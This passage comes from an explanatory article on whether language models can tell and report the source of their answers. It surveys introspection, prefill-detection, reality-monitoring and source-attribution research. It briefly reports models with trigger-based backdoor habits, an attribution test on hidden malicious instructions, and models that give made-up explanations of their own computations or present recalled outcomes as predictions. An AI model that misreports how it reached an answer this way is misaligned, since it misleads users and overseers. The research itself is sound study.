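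The conversations were also far simpler than most real ones. Each was under 300 tokens, and in the main experiments each contained one single-sentence document. The researchers used one wording of the source question and allowed only two replies, which did not include "both". They turned off Qwen's option to reason before answering, and they tried the steering and the clamps only on the smaller models. Nobody has yet shown that a chatbot with a long system prompt, five search results and a stored memory relies on a similar trace to tell them apart.

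### Replies the model didn't write

Earlier work on a different question found that Claude depended on stored state in a similar way. Developers can write the start of a model's reply, which is called prefilling, and the model then sees those words as its own turn. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) investigated what Claude relies on to judge whether it meant to say the prefilled words. Anthropic first announced the study in October 2025, in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), so the models tested are no longer current.

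Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The model typically called it an accident. Lindsey repeated the conversation but added a pattern of activity associated with bread to the model's internal state while it processed the sentence, before the inserted reply. The model now tended to accept "bread" as intended.

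Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the injection clearly reduced how often Opus 4.1 disowned the reply, but only when it was made in layers around the middle of the model. Injecting a different word tested whether the disturbance alone was responsible. Injecting the right word after the reply, while the model was reading the question about it, didn't have the same effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its state before the reply, not just on whether the concept of bread was active when it was asked. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many of the other Claude models.

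When Opus 4.1 accepted the word, it also explained why the word had come to mind. These explanations were false, since the real cause was the injection. A source report could fail in the same way. Its verdict could depend on the model's earlier state, and its explanation of how the answer arose could be made up. In a related experiment, Lindsey injected a concept and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named it only about 20 per cent of the time under the best settings. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), large open models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and they tended to name common, concrete things instead.

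Lindsey acknowledges that adding a pattern from outside puts the model in an unnatural state. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, avoided this by swapping cache entries between two ordinary prompts, so their experiment is the most similar to the transplants described above. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its reply with "Haggis is". The model then had to say whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer.

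On five topics, Llama gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. The researchers then overwrote the cached entries for the user's message with entries from a prompt that had asked about haggis. This changed the verdict even when they did it after the reply was complete. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth. It seems that the model had compared its reply with what the user's message had led it to plan, and the new entries made the two agree.

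The opposite exchange made the model disown a reply it had written freely. The researchers tried the exchange at several moments and counted a topic as a success if any of them worked. By that measure it worked on all eight topics, but it worked on only five when made from the first word of the reply. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from a few prompts and one model.

The model can detect a mismatch between a word and the model's earlier state, so none of this requires a hidden log of which words it produced. For the same text at the same positions, the model stores the same keys and values whether it chose a word or a developer inserted it. If an inserted reply is what the model would have said anyway, there is no mismatch to detect.

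### How people tell memory from imagination

Psychologists face a similar question about human memory. People form memories of events they imagine as well as events they perceive, and *The Generative Adversarial Brain* credits Johnson and her collaborators with drawing attention to the difficulty this creates. Deciding whether a memory comes from perception or imagination is called reality monitoring.

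In Johnson and colleagues' framework, memories carry no label for their source. According to *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, people infer the source from several cues. A memory with rich sensory detail and a clear setting probably comes from perception, while one that includes the mental effort of producing it probably comes from imagination. People can use the same reasoning to tell two outside sources apart. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that it was on the radio and not on television.

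People also use their general knowledge. *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* gives the example of a person who decides that a memory of a flying pig must be imagined because pigs can't fly. A model can similarly judge an answer against what it already knows. This check would rule out the pig and "Tokyo", but it doesn't help with a plausible memory or with "Paris". The source trace resembles the other cues people use, in that the model's report draws on a by-product of earlier processing. Unlike a person, a model can usually reread the exact words of the conversation.

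### The model's own words after a delay

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) used a test designed for people on six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Meta's Llama models. In some trials the model received a pair of related words and had to repeat the second one. In others it received only the first word and had to come up with the second itself. It then had to say whether the second word was external (supplied) or internal (its own).

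When the question came straight after the word, every model identified all of its own words correctly. Results for supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 70B scored 94.4 or 100 per cent, depending on how the researchers divided the task into messages, while the 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored 47.9 per cent in one version. That low score makes the perfect scores on the models' own words less impressive, because a model that always claimed the word as its own would also score 100 per cent on them.

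Some of the errors with supplied words arose before the models judged the source. Models sometimes wrote a different word instead of repeating the one they had just received. The same Gemma model did this in 63.2 per cent of trials when it had to do everything in one reply. If it then called the word its own, the researchers marked the answer wrong, though it was arguably right because the model had come up with that word itself.

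In the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before the questions about sources began. In half the conversations, the researchers told the model after each trial whether it had been right.

| Test after the delay | Own words identified | Supplied words identified |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% |
| With feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| Average | 47.6% | 66.4% |

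Guessing would score 50 per cent in both columns. Without feedback, the models score higher on supplied words mostly because they tend to answer "external". The average of the two columns is about 57 per cent with or without feedback, only slightly better than chance. One version of Gemma labelled all its own words as supplied in 376 of 400 conversations. Llama 3.3 70B was the clear exception and could tell the two kinds of word apart reasonably well even without feedback.

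People who take similar tests also tend to mistake imagined words for ones they perceived, though they score well above chance. Ranjan and colleagues treat this as a loose comparison because the human studies had different designs. The models' confidence may be the more worrying result for users. After the delay, their confidence ratings on a six-point scale differed by an average of 0.001 between right and wrong judgments, so a confident claim about who had introduced a word was no more likely to be correct than a hesitant one.

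It is odd that delay hurt so much, since the test took place in the same conversation and the model should still have been able to reread the earlier messages. The researchers left the context length at their software's default. If that was short, the longest conversations may have lost their earliest turns, leaving the model unable to look up who had written what.

### Recognising a role

Another possibility is that many models barely distinguish their own messages from other people's. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in the assistant's, the user's or the system's message and asked 25 open models who had written it. Qwen3.8 27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the text was in the assistant's message and at most 0.07 otherwise. Only seven of the 25 models recognised their own messages in this way.

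Thirteen models, including all seven that recognised their own messages, processed text in their own turn in a measurably distinct state, which the researchers call a self-index. In six of those seven, the researchers replaced a few components of the self-index with those from the same text in a user's turn, and the rate of "you" answers fell to at most 0.07. Giving a user's message the assistant's components made the models claim it as their own more often, though the size of the effect varied widely. The other six models with a self-index didn't use it when asked, so a model can hold information about where a text came from and still fail to report it.

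Li and colleagues measured how a model treats the role that the conversation assigns to a message, whether or not the model wrote it. A model that passes will also claim a message that someone else wrote and put in its turn. Claude needed more than the role to reject "bread", because the inserted word was in the right role and only its content was unexpected.

Telling whether an answer came from training or from the context is a different task again. In the word-pair test, both kinds of word are in the context when the model judges them, so it can get every answer right by checking whose turn each word first appeared in. That check doesn't help with a source report, because an answer is always in the model's turn, wherever its content came from. When a model reads the false sentence about France and answers "Tokyo", the word counts as the model's own in a test of reality monitoring but as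 the document's in a source report. The partner word that a model invents for a pair doesn't come purely from training either, since the model chose it to go with a word in the prompt. And a user may supply a word that the model would have produced anyway. A chatbot could therefore track perfectly who said what and still be wrong about whether it needed the user's file.

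## What models can report about their own training and methods

Chatbots also make broader claims about themselves, such as "I was trained to be careful with medical questions" or "I learned this from my training data". A trace in the KV cache can't support such claims, because the cache covers only the current conversation. A model could still describe itself correctly if training affected what it writes about itself as well as how it behaves.

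### Describing a trained habit

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Tell Me About Yourself*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to pick the riskier option in questions about money, using examples that never described this preference. When they later asked the model about its attitude to risk, with no examples in the context, it described itself as a risk-taker. A model trained on the safer options described itself as cautious, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the answer. Another model learned to write code with security flaws and, when asked, wrote, "The code I write is insecure".

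Conditional habits were harder for the models to describe. Some models had learned to behave unusually only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They could sometimes report having such a habit, but by default they couldn't name the trigger.

A model trained to write unsafe code might correctly describe this habit without examining its own behaviour. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suggest that the original training data may already have linked unsafe code with descriptions of it. Later training on unsafe code would then make the model more likely to produce those descriptions too.

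*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, describes a test in which researchers trained models to choose between options using random weights for each feature, so common sense about what people prefer was no guide to the weights. They asked for the choices and the self-descriptions in separate conversations, so the models couldn't work out the weights by rereading their own choices. Reports from models without this training had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the true weights, while the trained models could report them with some accuracy. But the trained models may have learned their preferences as facts during fine-tuning, then recalled them as they would recall the capital of France. They could then describe their preferences correctly without observing how they made any particular choice.

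In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about each of three fictitious chatbots. The training data described each chatbot's habit but included no sample replies. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

The researchers then placed one or more German replies in the model's own turns and asked for its name. It answered "Pangolin" at least 84 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent when the conversation contained no German replies. It failed to identify itself as either of the other chatbots from their replies, and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed with all three.

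In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained the model to write like Axolotl, in seven rounds with a rising share of words that begin with vowels. After four rounds, about half the words in its answers began with vowels. A model without the earlier descriptions reached that level only after seven. The model called itself Axolotl most often after the second round. From the sixth round it did so less often than before the rounds began, even though its vowel habit had grown stronger. Imran and colleagues suggest that the later training may have overwritten what the model had learned about the chatbots.

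### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

A model may describe itself accurately but rely on evidence that another model could have learned from equally well. Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of knowing one's own mental states that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can feel but others have to infer from expressions, words or measurements. Researchers test whether a model has anything similar by comparing it with another model that has seen the same evidence about the first model's behaviour.

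In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their own hypothetical answers. Typically, they gave a model the beginning of a sentence and asked it to name the second character of its continuation without writing the continuation first. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a different model on the same kind of examples about the first, and tested both on new tasks.

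Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training data probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's score on Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples.

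The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about how GPT-4o would now behave. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting its old behaviour.

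Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally compute how it would continue, "Fuji", and then read off the second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story, because longer outputs are hard to compute in a single step.

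The advantage also disappeared when the models had to predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would influence an answer, a task much closer to reporting where an answer came from. Llama predicted its own reactions correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time.

Song and colleagues reached a negative conclusion with 21 open models and no fine-tuning. They gave each model pairs of sentences, usually one grammatical and one not, and measured its preference directly from the probabilities it assigned:

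ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and calculated a second preference, ΔMeta, from the probabilities of its possible replies. If model A has privileged access, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect better than it matches the ΔDirect of a very similar model B. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

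The models' replies and probabilities both usually favored the right sentence, but on sentence pairs where the models disagreed, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. Once the researchers controlled for similarity, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. They found the same when models chose between possible next words, including in nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where there was no right answer for all the models to agree on.

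### Why the two experiments disagree

Training is an obvious difference between the two studies, since Binder and colleagues fine-tuned their models to predict their own behaviour and Song and colleagues did not. Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly before fine-tuning. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 32.6 per cent of the time, about what it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better than the ones they tested.

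The choice of outside model probably matters as much. If a model predicts its own answers by simulating itself, it will predict them better than a model from another company, whose simulation produces different answers, but it may only tie with a nearly identical model, whose simulation produces the same ones. Binder and colleagues would count the first result as evidence of introspection, while Song and colleagues would count the second as evidence against it. Both findings could be right. Lindsey interprets them similarly, arguing that a model predicts itself better because it has access to its own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't show awareness of how it processes a question.

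Research from 2026 has not settled the matter. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour better than other models' explanations did, even when those models were stronger. Some of this advantage may come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which outsiders can't see, but Google's Gemma 3 models had an advantage without such reasoning. The outside explanations came from other model families, so Song and colleagues' objection about similarity still applies. Karvonen and colleagues, as described earlier, found no advantage for models that predicted themselves.

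*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) covers more models, twelve from six laboratories, and concludes that what they say about themselves is generic. Its tests include comparing these self-descriptions with what an outsider would predict and with answers to questions about a generic subject. These comparisons matter because a chatbot that calls itself helpful and cautious will often be right, even if it is only describing chatbots in general.

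A model may also seem to know a fact about itself that it has inferred from its own text. One earlier study treated a model's correct report of its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, as a form of introspection. But anyone who reads a wild paragraph can guess that the temperature was high. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, later work showed that the report followed the style of the text, not the actual setting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes another finding that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models'.

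### A learned account of how to add

Predicting an answer is also different from knowing how it came about. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found parallel paths. One estimates the sum, while another works out that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together, the paths produce 95.

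When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. This method gives 95, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal that Claude had wrongly described what it did. The tracing technique only approximates the model and could miss part of the computation, but the paths it found account for the answer without a carrying step.

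The mismatch makes sense given how the model learned the two skills. Training adjusted the weights to make correct sums more likely, whatever computation produced them. The model learned to explain sums from text in which people describe their own methods, and nothing in this process requires the explanation to match the computation. "How did you get that?" can also mean "How does one get that?", and the school method answers that second question well but doesn't help a user who wants to know what the model did.

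People also explain their actions with theories they have learned. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not.

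Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice by naming a plausible cause rather than by observing how they made it. In other studies they discussed, outsiders who knew only the situation named much the same causes as the people who had been in it. This comparison resembles the cross-prediction test for models, because an explanation an outsider could have given is weak evidence of privileged access.

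The comparison with people has limits. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know things about themselves that outsiders don't, such as what they were paying attention to or what they planned to do. A shopper's theory may also be wrong about a particular choice, but it is still a theory about how shoppers choose. When Claude says it carries the one, it is describing how people add, which seems to differ from how Claude adds.

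### When the training data ends

Most of what chatbots say about their training is hard to check, but an exception is the knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends. Researchers can compare the date a model gives with the one its developer publishes, and with the date after which the model's knowledge drops sharply.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed in *Dated Data* that even a developer's stated training cutoff date can mislead. They tested which monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from 2016 to 2023, each model predicted best. Models built on a dataset with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020 did best on that month's version. RedPajama, an open model, did best on versions from around 2019, although its data included a copy of Wikipedia from 2023. Newer collections of web pages still contained old copies of the articles, and the software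 meant to remove duplicates had missed many of them.

Newer tests use questions, so they can include commercial models. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looks for sudden drops in answer quality. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, share prices and interest rates. The last two columns of the table give the dates when knowledge dropped in each test, and two dates in one cell mean two separate drops.

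| Model | Model's own statement | Developer's date | News | Financial facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Oct 2024 | Sept 2024 | not tested | mid to late 2024 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | early 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb and Sept 2023 | mid-2021 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Apr 2024 | Jan 2025 | Feb 2023 and Dec 2024 | not tested |
| Grok-4 | late 2023 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2024 and Jan 2025 | not tested |
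| GPT-OSS-120B | Sept 2021 | July 2024 | Sept 2023 | not tested |

Llama 3.3 gives exactly the cutoff date its developer published, but its knowledge of financial facts fades about two and a half years earlier. It probably learned the date as a fact rather than working it out from what it knows. The financial questions are also narrow, and Llama's knowledge of news extends much later. Jia (2026) likewise warns in *HindsightBench* that the measured cutoff depends on the task. In Jia's tests of 15 models on predictions about financial markets, measured cutoffs were up to eight months earlier than the developers' dates.

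The cutoff GPT-OSS-120B gave, September 2021, is nearly three years earlier than its developer's date. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that training may have made the model's statements about its knowledge very conservative. It may instead have repeated a date from text about other chatbots, since September 2021 is the real cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. OpenChat 3.5, a small open model from another developer, gave the same date, although its knowledge of news seemed to extend to early 2023. This doesn't prove where the date came from, but it would be odd for both models to arrive at it by examining their own knowledge.

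A model would have trouble working out its own training cutoff. People go on writing about an event for years, so the last months before a cutoff have less coverage than they eventually will, and nothing in the training text marks a page as one of the last. A developer can put the date in the fine-tuning examples or the system prompt, and the model will then state it correctly without having worked it out. Binder and colleagues make the same point about the statement "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI", which is true of that model but probably comes from its fine-tuning data or its prompt.

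### When a model denies knowing something

A model can also behave as if its knowledge ended at its stated cutoff when it knows about later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that GPT-4o denied knowledge of any events from November 2023 onward, which fits its stated cutoff, but warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date.

Qian and colleagues measured how far such denials can be trusted. They first asked models to choose the correct value of each fact from a short list. They then asked again, listing each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing. GPT-5 chose correctly for 76 per cent of the facts used to measure knowledge, but claimed to know only 38 per cent of the whole set. When it said it didn't know a fact from before its measured cutoff, it was still right 75 per cent of the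 time, compared with about 27 per cent for guessing. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and then chose the correct figure, $55.51.

These denials may be honest, because GPT-5 had four prices to choose from, and recognising a number is easier than producing it unaided. Its claims were also somewhat informative, since it was right about 95 per cent of the facts it claimed to know. Other models claimed to know more than they did. Qwen3-8B, for example, claimed to know 71 per cent of the facts but chose correctly only 36 per cent of the time.

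When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling GPT-5 to answer as if the date were just before the event, the share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome already fell from 39 to 1 per cent, but its accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 per cent. The model had very probably learned many of these answers in training, but now presented them as predictions. If a user asked where one of these predictions came from, the model could easily describe economic reasoning and not mention that it had seen the outcome.

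### What "I was trained to" can rest on

Suppose a chatbot declines to recommend a dose of a medicine and explains, "I was trained to be careful with medical questions." Fine-tuning may have given it this habit and made it more likely to describe itself as careful, as happened with the models trained on risky and safe choices. The statement would then be right about the habit. It might also be right about the cause, but the model could have learned to give that explanation from the many texts in which chatbots and their developers explain such refusals. It would probably write much the same sentence if its caution came entirely from an instruction in the system prompt.

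The system prompt can also include the product's name, abilities or cutoff date. The chatbot can then repeat these details, so an out-of-date prompt can lead it to misstate its own model or abilities.

The claim "I learned this from my training data" is easier to get right, because an answer that isn't in the context must have come from the weights. But it is very little evidence that the answer is true, because the weights produce both facts learned from thousands of documents and answers the chatbot has just made up, and it can say the same about either.

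None of these statements is a memory of being trained. A person who says "I learned to swim at school" may remember the pool, but a model has no such record of its training. When GPT-4o called itself Pangolin, its fine-tuning had included no examples of Pangolin's replies, and researchers had inserted the German replies in its turns. The description of Pangolin in its weights and the matching text in its context were enough for it to falsely claim to be Pangolin.

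## Measuring the source without asking the model

Researchers can also measure where an answer came from without relying on the chatbot's account. A probe tests the model's internal activity for signs of the source. Context attribution removes parts of the context and records how much less likely the answer becomes. Training-data tracing searches for the training text behind an answer.

Each of these methods needs something ordinary users don't have. Probes need the model's weights, context attribution needs the exact probabilities the model assigns to words, and tracing needs the training data, which many developers keep private. All three work best when only one source could have supplied the answer.

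### Probes that recognise recall and reading

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one property from a model's internal state. Researchers can train one to recognise the source of an answer only if they have examples whose source they already know. Knowledge conflicts provide such examples, but a probe trained on them may learn how the model resolves conflicts rather than where its answers come from. Brink and colleagues therefore built AttriWiki, the dataset described earlier, in which each name has only one available source.

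The researchers start with a name in a Wikipedia passage and use three different prompts to test whether the model can produce it without the passage. If any prompt succeeds, they count the name as known. GPT-4o mini deletes known names from their passages, so the model has to recall them. It leaves unknown names in place but deletes a different name, so that a gap in the text doesn't reveal the source. The passage ends with a cue such as "The [description] is called", and the researchers save the model's internal state while it completes the sentence. They collected 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models.

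Their main probe blends the states of all the layers and converts the result into a probability that the model recalled the name:

p(recall) = σ(w · Σ α_ℓ h_ℓ + b)

Here h_ℓ is the state at layer ℓ, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the layer weights α_ℓ and the numbers w and b.

The researchers scored the probe with F1, a measure on which 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.5. The probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, better than guessing, because passages about obscure subjects use somewhat different words. Wording therefore explains some, but not most, of the probe's success.

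The probe also worked on other questions without further training. It classified 92 to nearly 100 per cent of answers correctly on SQuAD, where the model had to read a passage, and on WebQuestions, where it had to answer from memory. These results alone prove little, since a probe that only detected whether the prompt contained a passage would do just as well. So the researchers paired questions that a model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, and the probe still classified 92 per cent of the answers as recalled.

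The probe's score fell to 0.72 when the irrelevant passage contained the right answer in an unrelated sentence, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.54, close to guessing. The probe therefore responds partly to whether the answer appears in the context, as well as to whether the model took it from there.

### Wrong source, wrong answer

The probe can also help predict mistakes. When a model could answer from memory but the prompt included an irrelevant passage, answers that the probe attributed to the passage were up to about 70 per cent more likely to be wrong than answers it attributed to memory. When the correct answer depended on the passage, answers that the probe attributed to memory were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrong. Both figures are relative increases, not percentage points.

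A company could use such a probe to flag answers from a chatbot that is supposed to rely on retrieved documents. The company would still need other checks, because Brink and colleagues found many errors even when the model used the right source. The method works better for short answers built around a name than for long explanations. Each model needs its own probe, and retraining the model may require a new one.

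### Comparing internal states with and without the document

Yu and colleagues looked for signs that a model had seen the document in training. Their method, computational reality monitoring, borrows its name and its basic idea from the research on human memory described earlier. They run the model with the document and again without it, then compare its internal states at the last token:

shift_ℓ = (h_ℓ with document − h_ℓ without document) · v_ℓ

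The subtraction gives the change the document makes at layer ℓ, and the product measures how far that change extends along a chosen direction v_ℓ. A classifier combines these measurements from several layers to predict whether the document was in the training data.

The researchers tested nine models on Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random passage from the training data above a random new one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Their method scored 0.71 to 0.95, while methods based only on the probability the model assigned to the passage scored at most 0.60. Adding features from the models' outputs changed the average score by less than 0.01, which supports the researchers' argument that the text a model writes reveals little about whether it was trained on a document.

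A high score doesn't show where a particular answer came from. A model can read a document carefully even if the same document was in its training data. It can also recall a fact that a new document happens to repeat. Yu and colleagues accept this and describe their result as a step towards source attribution.

The classifier may also be partly separating older material from newer, because the passages in the training group all date from before March 2017 and the new ones from after February 2018. Matching the passages by topic changed the scores by at most 0.06 but didn't remove the gap in dates. The method also did well on a set of books but scored at chance, 0.48 to 0.55, on another benchmark. The researchers blame how that benchmark divides its texts, but the failure would also make sense if differences in date had helped the classifier elsewhere.

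### Scoring a passage by leaving it out

The removal test described earlier has the model answer the question again. Context attribution keeps the original answer and measures how much less probable it becomes when part of the context is missing. In its simplest form, called leave-one-out, it removes one passage at a time:

score = log p(answer | full context) − log p(answer | context without the passage)

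Suppose a user uploads the minutes of a committee meeting and an encyclopedia article about gold. The minutes are the only source for the date of the next meeting, 14 May. The article gives the chemical symbol for gold, Au, which the model can produce without the article. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Answer | Passage removed | Probability before | Probability after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
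| 14 May | Minutes | 0.95 | 0.004 | 5.5 |
| Au | Article about gold | 0.98 | 0.975 | 0.01 |
| Au | Minutes | 0.98 | 0.975 | 0.01 |
| 14 May | One of two copies of the minutes | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

Without the minutes, "14 May" becomes almost 240 times less likely, so the minutes get a high score. For "Au", the article that states the answer scores no higher than the minutes, which have nothing to do with gold. The last row shows the same effect within the context. If the user uploads the minutes twice, each copy scores near zero because the other is still there.

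### How ContextCite works

Leave-one-out needs a separate run for every passage, which becomes expensive when the passages are single sentences. *ContextCite*, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, needs fewer runs. It removes a random selection of sentences, computes the probability p of the original statement, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a linear model that predicts the result from the sentences that remained:

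log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here v₁ is 1 if the first sentence remained and 0 if it didn't, and the weight w₁ is that sentence's score. The left-hand side converts values between 0 and 1 to a scale without limits, which suits a linear model better. The fitting method, Lasso, penalises large weights and so sets most of them to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences.

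Random removal also helps with duplicates. Using the invented numbers above, and ignoring the penalty, a single copy of the minutes would get a weight of about 8.5. Two copies would get about 4.2 each, because the date would become improbable in the runs that remove both. The article about gold would get only about 0.2, because ContextCite can't remove what the model learned about gold in training.

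The method works well when the influential text could only have come from the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in documents and found that ContextCite gave the instruction the highest score more than 95 per cent of the time. Other researchers have reduced the computation needed for leave-one-out scores. *AttriBoT* (2024), for example, can use a smaller stand-in model to narrow down which passages to test.

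Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that if a model answers from its training, context attribution will show this by attributing the answer to no part of the context. But the gold example shows that a passage can also score near zero when it supports the answer.

### Testing the scores against known sources

Trinh and colleagues tested whether attribution scores could separate the two kinds of source. They fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts, which raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on related questions asked without any context from 42.2 to 76.6 per cent. They then gave the models 1,987 questions, each with three passages from the fine-tuning texts and three from a collection not used in fine-tuning.

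The researchers tried ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. None of these methods labels a passage as "context" or "weights", so the researchers added a rule for each. Roughly, the rules treated a high-scoring passage as information from the context and a low-scoring one as something the model already knew. The best result was 52 per cent correct labels, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

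This test is harsh because the researchers scored only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages. It didn't need passages from either collection, so removing either kind might change little. The labels also record whether a passage was in the fine-tuning data, not whether the model used it for its answer. The result shows that low scores are poor evidence that a passage was in the training data, but it is less informative about questions for which the model needs one passage and already knows another.

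In their other, more direct comparison, they scored the same passages before and after fine-tuning. The two rankings had an agreement of only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Scores also tended to fall after fine-tuning for the three methods that rely on the probability of the answer. A passage's score can drop because the model has learned the material, even though the words of the passage are the same.

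The usual evaluations of these methods don't reveal this problem, because they also rely on removing text. On one set of questions about Wikipedia articles, ContextCite's predictions of the effects of removing sentences had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured effects. A method can therefore predict the effect of removing a passage very accurately and still fail to show where the model could have got the information.

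### Finding the same words in the training data

To trace an answer to training, researchers can search the training data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. A sorted index of this data lets the tool trace a typical reply in about 4.5 seconds.

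OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of the reply that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the most distinctive ones, which are long or contain rare words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping stretches into a single highlight and ranks the documents by how closely they match the conversation's topic. A user who sees the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair can open a matching training document and often find the web page it came from.

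This helps with checking the claim, but a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. Suppose 5,000 training documents state the fact about the Space Needle. The model would almost certainly have learned it even if any one of them had been missing. If more than ten contain the same phrase, OLMoTrace shows a random ten. It also misses documents that state the fact in other words, which may have contributed just as much. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

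OLMoTrace doesn't distinguish between words the model recalled from training and words it copied from the prompt, because it only compares the reply with the training data. If a user pastes in an article that contains the sentence about the Space Needle and the chatbot copies it, OLMoTrace will find the same training documents as it would if the model had recalled the fact.

Exact matching has other weaknesses. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that when OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, the full highlighted passage may not appear anywhere in the training data. In code, renaming variables can hide the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that for code with renamed variables longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the original much lower than a method that tolerates such changes did.

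Matches may also fall in the less important parts of a reply. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by an OLMo model and found 86 per cent of the matching tokens in the model's reasoning and only about 1 per cent in its decisions. Decisions are probably much shorter than the reasoning, so these shares don't show how often the wording of a decision matches the training data. Still, tracing the phrases in an argument doesn't explain why the model reached its conclusion.

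### Estimating the influence of a training document

The direct way to find out whether a training document mattered would be to train the model again without it, but this is far too expensive for a large model. Influence functions estimate the effect instead. Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017:

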